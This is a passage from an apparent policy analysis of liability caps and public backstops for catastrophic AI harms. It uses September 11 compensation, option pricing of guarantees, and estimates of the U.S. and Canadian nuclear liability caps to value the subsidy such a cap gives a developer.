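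Removing the need to prove fault, as the bargain did, might help victims of AI more than it helped Duke's neighbors, because courts have not settled whether AI developers are liable without fault. Victims would still have to show that a particular model caused the damage, which is likely to be harder than tracing radiation to a reactor.

### Relief after the event

Critics can reply that Congress would pay the victims of a great disaster without any standing scheme. September 11 seems to support them, since few standing schemes offer anything as generous as the Victim Compensation Fund. Feinberg and colleagues report that the fund paid $7.049 billion within 33 months. The families of 2,880 people who died received an average of more than $2 million each, and 2,680 injured people received an average of nearly $400,000. Congress set no limit on the total and required the fund to decide each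 claim within 120 days. Of the bereaved families, 97 percent joined the fund, giving up their right to sue.

Congress created no fund like the September 11 one for the families of the 168 people killed in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans. Congress spent trillions of dollars supporting households and businesses during the pandemic, but its program for bereaved families offered at most $9,000 toward each funeral. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the September 11 fund, did not expect another like it. In *911 fund putting price on life* (2011), he said that using the taxpayer as an insurer was not part of American heritage.

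Even the September 11 fund left many people waiting. It closed in December 2003, before many rescue and cleanup workers knew they were ill. Congress reopened it for them in 2011 with a limit of $2.775 billion, added $4.6 billion in 2015, and removed the limit only in 2019 (Szymendera, 2024, *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)*). The federal health program that decides which illnesses qualify did not recognize any cancers until 2012. By January 2024, the reopened fund had awarded more than $12.6 billion to nearly 56,000 people, about ten times as many people as the original fund had compensated.

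The fund also paid only for death and physical injury. After a cyberattack that closed businesses and emptied bank accounts, a fund with the same terms would leave most of the losses uncompensated. Ad hoc relief can be quick and generous, but victims can't count on it or know beforehand which losses it will cover.

### Deaths on a mass scale

Compensation can replace some of a dead man's income for his widow, but it can't help him. This is true of any fatal accident, but it becomes a more serious objection to compensation as the number of deaths grows. At the September 11 average of about $2 million per death, an engineered disease that killed a million Americans would cost the government more than $2 trillion, or about two fifths of its annual revenue. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that health losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone were over $10 trillion.

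Compensation has no meaning in the most extreme case, human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect it. Trout concedes in a footnote that even governments are judgment-proof against existential risks, meaning those that threaten humanity's survival.

The argument from compensation is therefore strongest for disasters that ruin many people but kill few, such as a long failure of payment systems. It weakens as deaths mount, and the critics' concern that a backstop makes developers less careful becomes more important. Only prevention can really address the risk that a model helps someone build biological weapons, so compensation does little to justify a backstop that makes developers even modestly less thorough in testing for it.

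### A cap with an empty fund

Public money can run out too. The September 11 fund came close in February 2019, when its administrator cut pending and future awards by 50 to 70 percent to stretch the remaining money. Congress lifted the limit on its funding five months later, after sick responders lobbied for the change.

Another federal fund, which Congress established in 2015 for victims of state-sponsored terrorism, is designed to make partial payments. According to Edgeworth Economics' *An Empirical Analysis of Payments to Victims of the September 11th Attacks*, the fund distributes money as it becomes available and pays each claimant the same percentage of what they are due. Payments may continue until 2039, but claimants are not guaranteed to have received the full amount by then.

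Slow payment is easier to accept when victims keep their claim against whoever harmed them. A liability cap immediately removes the part of the claim above the limit, while public money may depend on future votes in Congress. If those votes fail, the developer keeps its protection and the victims bear the losses above the cap. A law could guard against this by making the cap take effect only after the government has paid.

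### Paying victims and relieving developers

The defenders' arguments establish that somebody should pay the victims, but most of the reasons given so far don't support letting the developer pay less. The developer may run out of money, the victims may have no insurance, and the government can't refuse to help. These are all reasons to use public money for losses that exceed the developer's assets.

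In 1977 McMillan held the cap unnecessary because Congress could have made all nuclear operators contribute to a larger pool, or paid victims from the federal treasury. Either would have spread the loss among people who gained from nuclear power. The cap added encouragement for private investors, which Burger accepted as a legitimate aim. But that aim depends on a view about how much nuclear power the country should have, and victims' need for compensation doesn't support that view.

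The two claims are linked in the Duke Power bargain, which sets a lower cap on liability in exchange for guaranteed payment. The bargain is attractive when the defendant is poor or the lawsuit might fail. It is much harder to defend when the developer has hundreds of billions of dollars, unless public money adds far more to the fund than the cap takes away.

The care model gives a rough estimate of how valuable compensation must be to justify relieving such a developer of liability. With $400 billion to lose and no backstop, the developer accepts a 0.125 percent chance of the trillion-dollar disaster. It could not pay $600 billion of the damage, so victims' expected loss is $750 million. A free indemnity for damage above $15 billion eliminates that loss, but it raises the chance of disaster to 3.3 percent and the expected damage to $33 billion, nearly all of it borne by taxpayers. Allowing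 for the money saved on safety, the indemnity is the better policy only if a dollar lost by a victim does more than 40 times as much harm as a dollar lost by a taxpayer.

That is a high requirement, but it depends heavily on what else the developer would lose. If a disaster would also cost it $100 billion of business that no indemnity covers, the required ratio falls to a little over four. That ratio is quite plausible for a family that has lost its home and savings, since $1 trillion spread over the whole American population is about $3,000 per person. Neither ratio includes the additional deaths.

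A fund that paid the victims and still took the developer's $400 billion would leave the chance of disaster at 0.125 percent. It would be better than no scheme as long as a dollar mattered even slightly more to a victim than to a taxpayer.

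## What a liability cap is worth to a developer

When a government pays for damage above a liability cap, some of its money goes to victims whom the developer could not have paid. The rest covers what the developer would otherwise have had to pay, and only that part is a subsidy. Economists normally value such protection as a put option.

### Put options

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, the strike price, on or before a given date. Someone who owns a $20 share and a put with a strike of $18 can sell the share for $18 even if it falls to $15. If the share rises, the owner ignores the put and keeps the gain. The seller of the put bears any loss below $18 and gets none of the gain, so the seller charges for it upfront.

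To find a fair payment, suppose the share will be worth either $25 or $15 in a year. Someone who buys three shares and ten puts will then have $75 in either case. If the share rises, the three shares are worth $75 and the puts are worthless. If it falls, the shares are worth $45 and each put pays $3. At 5 percent interest, a guaranteed $75 next year is worth $71.43 today. The shares cost $60 today, which leaves $11.43 for the ten puts, or $1.14 each. The San Francisco Fed's *The 1997 Nobel Prize in Economics* (1998) gets the same price by the same reasoning.

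This calculation doesn't use the probability that the share will fall, because the $20 price already reflects traders' views of that probability. No traded asset has a price that reflects the probability of an AI disaster in this way, so any valuation has to start from a guess.

### Merton's result

The economist Robert Merton applied option pricing to government guarantees in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees* (1977). If a company owes *D* and has assets worth *V* when the debt falls due, its lenders collect the smaller of the two, min(*V*, *D*), unless the debt is guaranteed. With a guarantee, the lenders collect all of *D*, and the guarantor pays the shortfall, max(*D* − *V*, 0). A put on the company's assets with a strike price of *D* pays the same amount, so the guarantee in effect lets the company sell its assets to the guarantor for *D* when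 they are worth less. *The Merton's Default Risk Model for Public Company* (2024) applies the same identity to the lenders, who without a guarantee hold the full debt minus a put.

Merton's main example was a bank whose deposits the government insures. Maude and Perraudin (1995), in *Pricing Deposit Insurance in the United Kingdom*, give his formula, which without dividends is

*G* = *D* · Φ(*y* + σ√*T*) − *V* · Φ(*y*), where *y* = [ln(*D*/*V*) − σ²*T*/2] / (σ√*T*).

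*G* is the value of the guarantee today, *D* is the debt it covers, and *V* is the current value of the firm's assets. *T* is the number of years until the guarantor next audits the firm, when it closes the firm if the assets are worth less than the debt. The volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of the yearly return on the assets. Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable (a bell curve) falls below the number in brackets, and ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the guarantor's expected payout on the debt, and the second is the expected value of the assets it receives in exchange.

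For a firm with $100 billion of assets and an audit in one year, the formula gives these values:

| Guaranteed debt | Guarantee's value at 20% volatility | Guarantee's value at 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| $80 billion | $1.2 billion | $6.4 billion |
| $90 billion | $3.6 billion | $10.6 billion |

Higher leverage, meaning more debt for the same assets, makes the guarantee more valuable because a smaller fall in the assets' value would cause a shortfall. Higher volatility also makes it more valuable because the guarantor pays for bad outcomes and gets no share of good ones. If the firm owes $80 billion and its assets are equally likely to be worth $90 billion or $110 billion, the guarantor never pays. If they are equally likely to be worth $60 billion or $140 billion, the guarantor pays $20 billion half the time, although the average value is still $100 billion.

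In *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, Acker and Jacewitz applied the formula to four large stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. A 90-day guarantee would have cost from almost nothing to nearly 13 cents a year per dollar covered, depending on the issuer and the date. The cost rose with volatility and fell when issuers held more assets in reserve. Acker and Jacewitz could estimate volatility because the tokens trade every day and some issuers publish their assets and debts.

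### From bank debts to AI damages

A bank usually fails because its assets lose value while its debts stay the same. An AI disaster would instead leave the developer owing enormous damages, probably within days. Maude and Perraudin point out that if audits cost nothing, regulators could watch a bank constantly and close it as soon as its net worth reached zero, which would make the guarantee worth nothing. But no auditor could close an AI developer before the damages from a trillion-dollar cyberattack exceeded its assets.

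Merton's formula also assumes that asset values change smoothly, which poorly describes one sudden loss. His payoff still applies, so the simplest approach is to multiply it by the probability of a disaster.

Let *L* be the damage and *A* the most the developer could pay. Without any special law, the company's owners and creditors lose min(*L*, *A*). They already hold a put option, since they can hand over assets worth *A* and walk away from a debt of *L*. The victims sold them this option, involuntarily and for nothing, and bear any damage above *A*.

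A liability cap of *K* lowers the developer's loss to min(*L*, *A*, *K*). The added subsidy is the expected difference,

*S* = E[min(*L*, *A*)] − E[min(*L*, *A*, *K*)],

where E means the average over everything that might happen in a year, including no disaster at all. If *K* is at least *A*, the two terms are equal and the subsidy is zero. The defense of a cap by Trout, that bankruptcy limits liability anyway, holds fully only in this case.

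With *A* at $400 billion and *K* at $15 billion, the split between developer and victims depends on the size of the disaster. The table assumes that victims win their full damages in court and that the government pays everything above the cap.

| Damage | Developer pays without a cap | Developer pays with the cap | Government money that relieves the developer | Government money that victims would not otherwise get |
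|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $15 billion | $85 billion | Nothing |
| $1 trillion | $400 billion | $15 billion | $385 billion | $600 billion |

In the $100 billion disaster, the whole $85 billion of public money is a subsidy, because the developer could have paid the victims itself. The damage would have to exceed $400 billion before public money compensated anyone who would otherwise have gone unpaid.

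The calculation also assumes that the cap covers every claim. According to Sellers, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. A law that capped only lawsuits by injured strangers would leave such promises in force, so the cap would be worth less.

As with a bank, the volatility of losses matters as well as their expected size. Suppose one model has a 1 percent chance of causing $15 billion of damage and another has a 0.015 percent chance of causing $1 trillion. Expected damage is $150 million for both, but under the cap the developer's expected liability is $150 million for the first and only $2.25 million for the second. Without the cap, its expected liability for the second would be $60 million. The possibility of bankruptcy already gives the developer an incentive to prefer the model with the rarer, larger disaster,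 and the cap makes that incentive much stronger.

### The trillion-dollar case at half a percent a year

If the trillion-dollar disaster has a 0.5 percent chance of happening in any year and no smaller disaster is possible, the government's expected cost is $4.925 billion a year, which is 0.5 percent of the $985 billion it would pay. This calculation holds the probability fixed, although the care model predicts that a cap would raise it.

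Of the $4.925 billion expected cost, $1.925 billion (0.5 percent of $385 billion) relieves the developer and its creditors. The other $3 billion (0.5 percent of $600 billion) reaches victims who would otherwise go unpaid. So about 39 percent of the expected cost is a subsidy.

How shareholders and lenders divide the $1.925 billion depends on who gets paid first in a bankruptcy. If the company owes lenders $50 billion and victims rank ahead of them, the cap is worth $250 million a year to the lenders and $1.675 billion to the shareholders. Because lenders compete with each other, they would probably pass their share on to the company as lower interest.

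A cap with no public money behind it is worth the same $1.925 billion to the developer, but the victims pay for it instead of the government.

The implicit subsidy is the cap's value to the developer minus any fee the developer pays. A fee of $1.925 billion a year would eliminate it. If the government charged its full expected cost of $4.925 billion, the developer would be $3 billion a year worse off than with no backstop, because it would be paying for losses that bankruptcy now lets it escape. Few developers would choose to buy cover at that price, which supports Trout's decision to make the government's cover mandatory in his plan for risk-priced fees.

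Trout and colleagues note that the nuclear scheme has earned the government modest net revenue. But a government backstop is like a put option, whose seller makes money until a crash. In the AI example, a century has a 61 percent chance of passing without a disaster. In that case, a government that charged only $100 million a year would have collected $10 billion and paid nothing, even though its fee covered just 2 percent of the expected cost.

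### A developer with little to lose

If the developer has only $5 billion of assets and everything else stays the same, it loses $5 billion in the disaster with or without the cap, so the subsidy is zero. The government's expected cost is still $4.925 billion a year, but all of it goes to victims who would otherwise have gone unpaid. They would still be short by the $10 billion between the developer's assets and the cap, unless the law required the developer to insure that amount.

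A law that provides only compensation when it applies to a start-up can therefore be a large subsidy when it applies to a giant. A cap fixed in dollars also becomes more valuable to a company as the company grows. Trout put Anthropic's valuation at about $60 billion, using figures from early 2025. On November 19, 2026, the company ended its first day on the stock market worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

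Uncertainty about that growth also makes the cap worth more. Trout expects AI start-ups to end up either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all. A company might be equally likely to have $5 billion or $45 billion when disaster strikes. The $15 billion cap would save it nothing in the first case and $30 billion in the second. With a 0.5 percent yearly chance of disaster, the subsidy averages $75 million a year. If the company were certain to have $25 billion, the average of the two amounts, the subsidy would be $50 million a year.

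Stock market value is a poor guide to *A*, though, because *A* is what victims could collect. Trout observes that these start-ups mostly own intangible assets, such as algorithms and brand names, which often lose much of their value when a company defaults. Staff can also leave for a competitor, since California does not enforce noncompete clauses. Data centers and chips would hold their value better, if the developer owned rather than rented them.

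### What investors would pay for the cap

For the developer worth $400 billion, a subsidy of $1.925 billion a year is about 0.48 percent of the firm's value. The cap would therefore lower the return investors need in years without a disaster by roughly half a percentage point. If the protection were permanent and investors discounted future benefits at 10 percent a year, it would be worth about $19 billion today.

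The subsidy of half a percent a year is a bad measure of how the cap affects incentives, because it shrinks with the probability of disaster while the amount the developer stands to lose in one stays the same. At a probability of 0.01 percent a year, the subsidy is only $38.5 million, but the cap still removes 96 percent of that loss.

The cap could also be worth more to investors than $1.925 billion, because a developer that survives a disaster keeps things a bankruptcy would destroy, such as teams that work well together and customer contracts. If these were worth another $200 billion, the cap would be worth an extra $1 billion a year to the developer. This gain wouldn't come at the expense of victims or taxpayers, because nobody would have received that value in a bankruptcy.

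Investors will also pay more than the expected payout for protection that pays when they are short of money. A disaster large enough to bankrupt a leading developer would probably lower the prices of other AI shares, and perhaps of the whole market. An investor who values an extra dollar in such a crash at $2 would pay $3.85 billion a year for protection with an expected payout of $1.925 billion. Taxpayers would also be poorer after the crash, so the government's expected cost understates their burden.

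No one knows how large this premium is. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds, whose buyers would put up money, earn interest on it and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster occurred. Its guess is an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a yearly payment to investors of 10 to 14 percent, five to seven times the expected loss. At that ratio, the relief in the trillion-dollar case would be worth $9.6 billion to $13.5 billion a year, or up to 3.4 percent of the developer's value.

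Those multiples are probably too high for this purpose. They rest on the prices of existing catastrophe bonds, most of which cover natural disasters. The article raised them because AI risk is new and hard to model, so they include a charge for that uncertainty as well as for bad timing. According to the article, investors could offset some of the timing risk by betting against technology shares, and the market will start small. Five developers paying about $10 million a year each would support at most $500 million of cover, about 0.1 percent of the relief the cap provides in the example.

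### How far the answer depends on the guesses

The subsidy is proportional to the probability of disaster. For the $400 billion developer, it is $192.5 million a year at a probability of 0.05 percent and $19.25 billion at 5 percent. Expert opinion does little to narrow this range. Lawfare cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI causes an extinction-level event, while a tenth of respondents said 25 percent or more. These are probabilities of extinction, not yearly probabilities of a disaster that leaves survivors to compensate. But if experts disagreed as widely about such disasters, the resulting estimates of the subsidy would also differ fivefold.

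Uncertainty about the size of the loss causes a different problem. The example allows only one disaster, of exactly $1 trillion. A more realistic model allows for any size, with larger losses less likely. Actuaries often use a Pareto distribution for extreme losses. If the yearly chance of a loss above $15 billion is 1 percent, the chance of a loss above some larger amount *x*, in billions, is

P(*L* > *x*) = 1% × (15/*x*)^α.

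The exponent α sets how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. A low α means a heavy tail, in which very large losses are relatively common. When α is above 1, the expected loss above the $15 billion cap is 1% × 15/(α − 1) billion dollars a year.

| Exponent α | Government's expected yearly cost | Part that relieves a $400 billion developer | Subsidy as a share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
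| 2 | $150 million | $144 million | 96% |
| 1.5 | $300 million | $242 million | 81% |
| 1.2 | $750 million | $361 million | 48% |
| 1.1 | $1.5 billion | $420 million | 28% |
| 1 | Infinite | $493 million | – |

At an exponent of 1, a loss ten times as large is one tenth as likely. Covering the layer of damage between $100 billion and $1 trillion then costs the government an expected $345 million a year. The layer between $1 trillion and $10 trillion costs the same, as does every tenfold layer after it, so the total expected cost is infinite however high the cap is. With an exponent below 1, each layer costs more than the one before it.

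Damage can't exceed the value of everything that could be destroyed, so the true expected cost is finite, but it depends heavily on the maximum damage included in the calculation. At an exponent of 1, the government's expected cost is $630 million a year if it stops paying at $1 trillion of damage and $1.32 billion a year if it stops at $100 trillion.

The cap can save the developer at most $385 billion in one disaster, so the subsidy is always finite. A heavier tail raises the subsidy somewhat, but it raises the compensation far more. For people who expect the most extreme disasters, a backstop is therefore mainly compensation for victims. It is mostly a subsidy if the main worry is disasters of $50 billion or $100 billion and the developer could have paid for them.

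### What market prices can't yet show

Researchers have sometimes inferred the value of a government guarantee from market prices. Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, compared put options on individual American banks with put options on an index of the financial sector. During the 2007–2009 crisis, the cost gap between the two quadrupled. They attributed much of the increase to a belief that the government would rescue the sector as a whole, which made insurance against a collapse of the index unusually cheap.

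A similar study of AI developers would have almost no data. Anthropic was the first major AI lab to list its shares, and exchanges began trading options on them on November 23, 2026 (Bulusu, *US venues to roll out Anthropic options*, 2026). The next day the shares fell by as much as 13 percent, to about a third below the previous week's peak, and Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported no clear cause. A cap worth $19 billion would add about 1 percent to the value of a $1.75 trillion company, too little to detect among movements of that size.

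A longer record would help only in part. A put on Anthropic's shares pays the same whether they fall because of a disaster, a better rival or the end of an investment boom, so its price reflects all these risks combined. Share prices also contain no information about damage beyond what the company could pay. Shareholders lose everything once damages reach the value of the firm, so they are no worse off if the total is $5 trillion rather than $500 billion, even though that total determines how much the government would pay victims.

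Investors also have no cap to price. Pringle reported that the Treasury secretary has rejected one, although share prices may already reflect some hope of a rescue.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what a liability cap would be worth to an AI developer. The dollar figures here illustrate how the subsidy works and are not forecasts, because the 0.5 percent probability and the trillion-dollar loss are invented. The same arithmetic applies to any inputs.

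In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) proposes that the federal government require insurers to estimate what the most severe AI risks would cost them, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. This would produce better figures for the loss. Insurers could work out how much a specified cyberattack would damage their customers' businesses without knowing how likely it was, though the probability would still be a matter of judgment.

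## What the nuclear liability cap has been worth

American reactor owners have had a liability cap since 1957. Economists' main estimates of its value to them run from about $600,000 to $22 million a year per reactor, and one range goes far higher. The estimates differ partly because of the choice of method and partly because of mistakes.

### Inferring the risk from premiums

No insurer sells cover above the cap, so that cover has no market price. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price‐Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated its value from the premium that owners paid for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident. They fitted a curve to both, showing how likely accidents of every size were. The curve's average damage above the cap indicates what full insurance would have added to an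 owner's costs. They valued the cap at $60 million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) when the limit was $560 million, and at $22 million after Congress raised it to $7 billion in 1988.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contract. The insurers paid the first $160 million of damage from any accident, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the insurers paid only when total damage was below $160 million. Under that assumption, small accidents alone had to account for the whole premium, so the estimated frequency of accidents was too high. Correcting the error reduced Dubin and Rothwell's two estimates to $13.3 million and $2.3 million.

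Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), set out the corrected method. If *q* is the damage from an accident in millions of dollars, the curve has to satisfy two conditions:

E[min(*q*, 160)] = 0.28 and P(*q* > 10,000) = 0.0000008.

The first means that the insurer expects to pay out $280,000 a year per reactor. The second means that the chance of an accident costing more than $10 billion is 8 in 10 million a year.

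However, their method of fitting the curve was too loose. They divided one side of each condition by the other, multiplied the two ratios together and looked for a product close to one. A curve with a first ratio of 2 and a second of 0.5 also gives a product of one, even though it meets neither condition. Solving both conditions exactly puts the subsidy for losses above the $7 billion cap at about $50,000 per reactor-year, not $2.3 million.

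Their results for Canada show the same problem. They ran ten scenarios for a reactor at Darlington, Ontario, with worst-case damage between C$1 billion and C$100 billion and a yearly chance of either one in 100,000 or one in a million. In nine of the ten, the expected yearly damage is roughly a thousandth of the worst case. That equals the yearly cost of a worst-case accident every thousand years, at least a hundred times as often as in the scenarios.

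Heyes disowned the estimates for a different reason. He wrote in Regulation in 2002 that the method uses premiums to infer what insurers privately know about the risk. This works only if somebody at the insurance company knows the true odds of a meltdown, and he was sure that nobody there does. He called this "symmetric ignorance." He did not think his own estimate was closer to the truth than Dubin and Rothwell's, and said the true figure might well be ten times his. Rothwell also said that the approach should be re-examined.

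### Mistakes in the retelling

Writers on nuclear subsidies often cite a federal figure of about $30 million per reactor-year. This is Dubin and Rothwell's result converted into 1991 dollars, not a separate estimate. Andersen, Rasmussen and colleagues (1992) made the conversion in *Federal Energy Subsidies*, a report by the Energy Information Administration. They got $27.7 million, which they multiplied by 110 reactors to reach $3 billion a year. They warned that their figures for regulations were much less secure than the report's other figures, and that they had not examined the assumptions behind the regulatory figures. An article on the environmental news site Grist nonetheless presented the figure as the agency's own finding, and concluded from it that the cap had probably been worth more than $100 billion since 1957.

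The figures in cents per kilowatt-hour are even less reliable. A typical large reactor produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so $2.3 million per reactor-year is 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour. Heyes reported in Regulation that his analysis with Liston-Heyes implied 2 to 3 cents, roughly a hundred times as much. He may have been thinking of the Canadian results, which reach 2.8 to 3.6 cents only if the worst accident does C$100 billion of damage. His own guess was that the subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents. The top of that range would be $2.4 billion a year for one reactor, several times the wholesale value of its electricity.

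*Nuclear Power* (Koplow 2011), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, cites Heyes for a range of 0.5 to 2.5 cents, but neither range in Heyes's article matches this. Koplow's own range is 0.1 to 2.5 cents. Its upper figure comes to $200 million per reactor-year, nine times Dubin and Rothwell's uncorrected estimate, and no calculation of accident risk in the American studies supports it.

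### Working from engineering studies

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor-year without relying on premiums. The office took accident probabilities from a 1990 study that included the Surry plant in Virginia, and injuries and property damage from a 1982 federal model of a radioactive release at the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. It added that even a $6 million premium would raise the cost of power from a new plant by only 1 percent.

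The office's published figure of $600,000 a year does not follow from its stated inputs. An accident that does about $500 billion of damage and happens three times in 100 million years would cost an average of $15,000 a year, a fortieth of that figure. The mistake is probably in the stated frequency. The office also cites a rate of at most once in a million years for a fire that causes an accident with more than 1,000 deaths. At that rate and $500 billion each, such accidents would cost $500,000 a year, which is close to the published figure. Either way, the cap is worth less than 1 percent of the cost of power if the engineers' probabilities are right.

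The following table converts the estimates at 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The dollar figures are in the prices that each study used.

| Estimate | Basis | Value per reactor-year | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | Premiums | $22 million | 0.28 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | Premiums, corrected | $2.3 million | 0.03 |
| Congressional Budget Office | Engineering studies | $600,000 | 0.008 |
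| The same office's stated inputs | Engineering studies | $15,000 | 0.0002 |
| Koplow | Range from earlier work | $8 million to $200 million | 0.1 to 2.5 |

Koplow's report appeared in February 2011, a month before the Fukushima accident, which gave later writers actual cost figures to work from. Earth Track, Koplow's consultancy, has since pointed out that even the official estimate of the cleanup cost is more than 15 times the maximum the American industry pool could pay. That estimate may include work on the site itself, since press accounts put the public damages at a little over $90 billion.

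Even when the damage is known, the estimate could be almost any figure in the table, depending on the probability of an accident. Suppose a similar accident left $200 billion of damage above the cap. At three accidents in 100 million reactor-years, the expected cost is $6,000 a year per reactor. At one in a million it is $200,000, and at one in 10,000 it is $20 million. An anti-nuclear campaigner told Canadian legislators that the utility Ontario Hydro itself had estimated the chance of an accident at one in 10,000.

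Koplow objected to the low estimates because the industry has fought for more than half a century to keep the cap. He suggested that the cap's main value may lie in cheaper capital. This is plausible, because an investor may refuse a small chance of ruin even when the expected loss is trivial. If the odds of an accident are one in a million each year, a utility with $20 billion to lose has an expected loss of only $20,000 a year, which would not stop anyone from building a reactor. If investors would have refused to invest without the cap, they either thought an accident was much more likely than the engineers did or demanded a very large premium for bearing the risk. The industry may also have exaggerated its need when it asked Congress for protection.

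### Whether an unused cap is a subsidy

No American accident has come near the cap, and some defenders conclude that it has cost nothing. The economist Benjamin Zycher made this argument in 1992, and Heyes answered it with his example of free car insurance. Marvin Fertel of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, told a Senate subcommittee in 2002 that electricity prices already included the cost of Price-Anderson cover, so there was no federal subsidy. Heyes replied in *Regulation* that prices do include the cover reactor owners buy, but that the subsidy is the additional cover they don't have to buy.

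Zycher later made a better argument in *Is the Nuclear Liability Limit a Subsidy, or Not?* (The Hill, 2016). People can also reduce the damage from a reactor accident by living and building somewhere else. If they expect full compensation, too many will settle near the plant, just as generous disaster grants encourage building in hurricane zones. A cap leaves neighbors with part of the risk, which gives them a reason to stay away. Zycher conceded that this fails if the government would pay the victims anyway, and that operators should still face substantial liability because they can prevent many accidents most cheaply.

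Under this argument, the cap may be efficient, but an efficient cap can still subsidize owners by saving them money. The argument also depends on neighbors knowing that they are exposed to the risk. A hospital can't move out of range of a cyberattack, and its managers may not know which developer's model could be used in one.

In a 2002 policy brief quoted in Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, Rothwell concluded that the act had involved "no direct subsidy." He compared the situation under the act with that of an ordinary company in a hazardous business, which insures what it can and goes bankrupt if the damage exceeds its assets. He argued that the public is better protected under the act.

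His comparison shows a fault in all the estimates in the table. They value full insurance above the cap, but a cap relieves an owner only of what it could have paid. Suppose an accident does $100 billion of damage. Without the cap, a utility with $20 billion of assets would lose all of them. With the cap, it pays only its share of the industry pool, about $158 million, and so saves nearly $20 billion. A company whose only asset is a $2 billion reactor saves less than $2 billion. Government auditors found in 2004 that such single-purpose companies owned nearly 30 percent of American reactors, according to Koplow. The estimates therefore count much of the damage from very large accidents as a subsidy, even though the owner could never have paid for it.

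For smaller accidents, however, the estimates understate how much the responsible owner saves. They include only damage above the industry's limit of several billion dollars, but the owner stops paying long before that because other reactor owners contribute most of the money in the industry's pool. An accident with $10 billion of damage might cost taxpayers nothing and still save the responsible utility more than $9 billion, at the other owners' expense.

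A clean record proves little about what the cap has been worth. In 2009 the Canadian Nuclear Association defended a cap far below the cost of a severe accident by saying the industry had never had an accident claim, according to Electricity Forum's *Ottawa boosts liability limit for nuclear companies*. Ontario Hydro had 19 reactors. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per year, the fleet would still have had a 93 percent chance of running for 40 years without one. At one in a million, the chance would have been 99.9 percent. A clean record is therefore almost as likely at the higher risk as at the lower one, although the subsidy is a hundred times as large.

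The American scheme's modest net revenue is no better as evidence, because a seller of put options also makes money until the market crashes.

### The Canadian trial

The fullest public argument over whether a cap makes operators careless took place in an Ontario courtroom. Canada's Nuclear Liability Act of 1970 capped an operator's liability at C$75 million and exempted the makers of reactor parts from all liability. Energy Probe, an environmental group, challenged the act in the 1980s with the City of Toronto and several individuals.

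The government and the utilities said the case was premature because no accident had happened. *Path cleared for test of nuclear liability law* (Claridge, 1989) reported that the Ontario Court of Appeal let it go ahead in April 1989, finding "some chance" that the plaintiffs could prove their allegations. According to *The Nuclear Liability Act vs Property insurance* (1989), the court accepted that the act might already be making parts suppliers less careful. *Nuclear act loopholes under fire* (1989) quoted Ontario Hydro's general counsel, who called it "spurious" to think that people who work at a plant and live nearby would become careless because of an insurance sum.

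Ralph Winter, a University of Toronto economist, testified for the plaintiffs, and Heyes printed extracts in Regulation. Winter relied on an Ontario Hydro memo that he said showed the utility had discretion over safety even under regulation and looked for alternatives to spending more on safety. Under cross-examination, he said that the risk of an accident must be higher when operators are liable for only a few cents on the dollar. He could not say whether it was 13 or 35 percent higher, and he did not believe anyone could.

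His evidence on the size of the subsidy was weaker. He cited Dubin and Rothwell's estimate of $22 million a year and said it came to roughly half the capital cost of a reactor. Over 40 years, at 5 percent interest, that has a present value of about $380 million, which is half the capital cost only if the reactor costs about $750 million. The estimate he gave the court was also American, and Heyes and Liston-Heyes later found it to be several times too high.

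The industry's main reply was that an operator has plenty to lose even if it isn't sued. Murray Stewart, president of the Canadian Nuclear Association, told a House of Commons committee in April 1997 that an operator that ran its plant unsafely would at least lose the plant and its output, and that workers might die. He also pointed to the federal regulator, which stationed inspectors at the plants. He argued that the government had a strong interest in preventing the worst damage because it would have to pay for it.

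Both points have force, but neither removes the problem. Heyes accepted that an accident would cost the operator an enormous amount under any law, but noted that the operator's losses would come nowhere near the $100 billion of a worst case. Operators also insure their own losses. Koplow found that Constellation Energy, an American utility, carried more than $6 billion of cover for its own property and lost output, 14 times the liability cover required for a new reactor at the same site. About half of that applied only to certain terrorist attacks, but even without it the ratio is seven to one. Ontario Hydro's plants had inspectors, yet the company shut down seven reactors in August 1997, four months after Stewart's testimony, when a report judged safety at its plants only "minimally acceptable." This shows that the value of the plant and the presence of inspectors had not been enough to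 keep standards high, though it doesn't show that the cap was to blame.

The trial judge, Blenus Wright, sided with the government. Each side later cited the findings that favored it. Stewart said the judge had found that the industry's safety culture was completely unrelated to the act. Norman Rubin of Energy Probe, in *The nuclear liability case is over*, said the judge had accepted that a catastrophic accident was possible and that the reactors' continued operation "would be in jeopardy" without the act's protection. The two accounts are compatible, and together they mean that the cap affected how much the reactors operated but not how much care their operators took.

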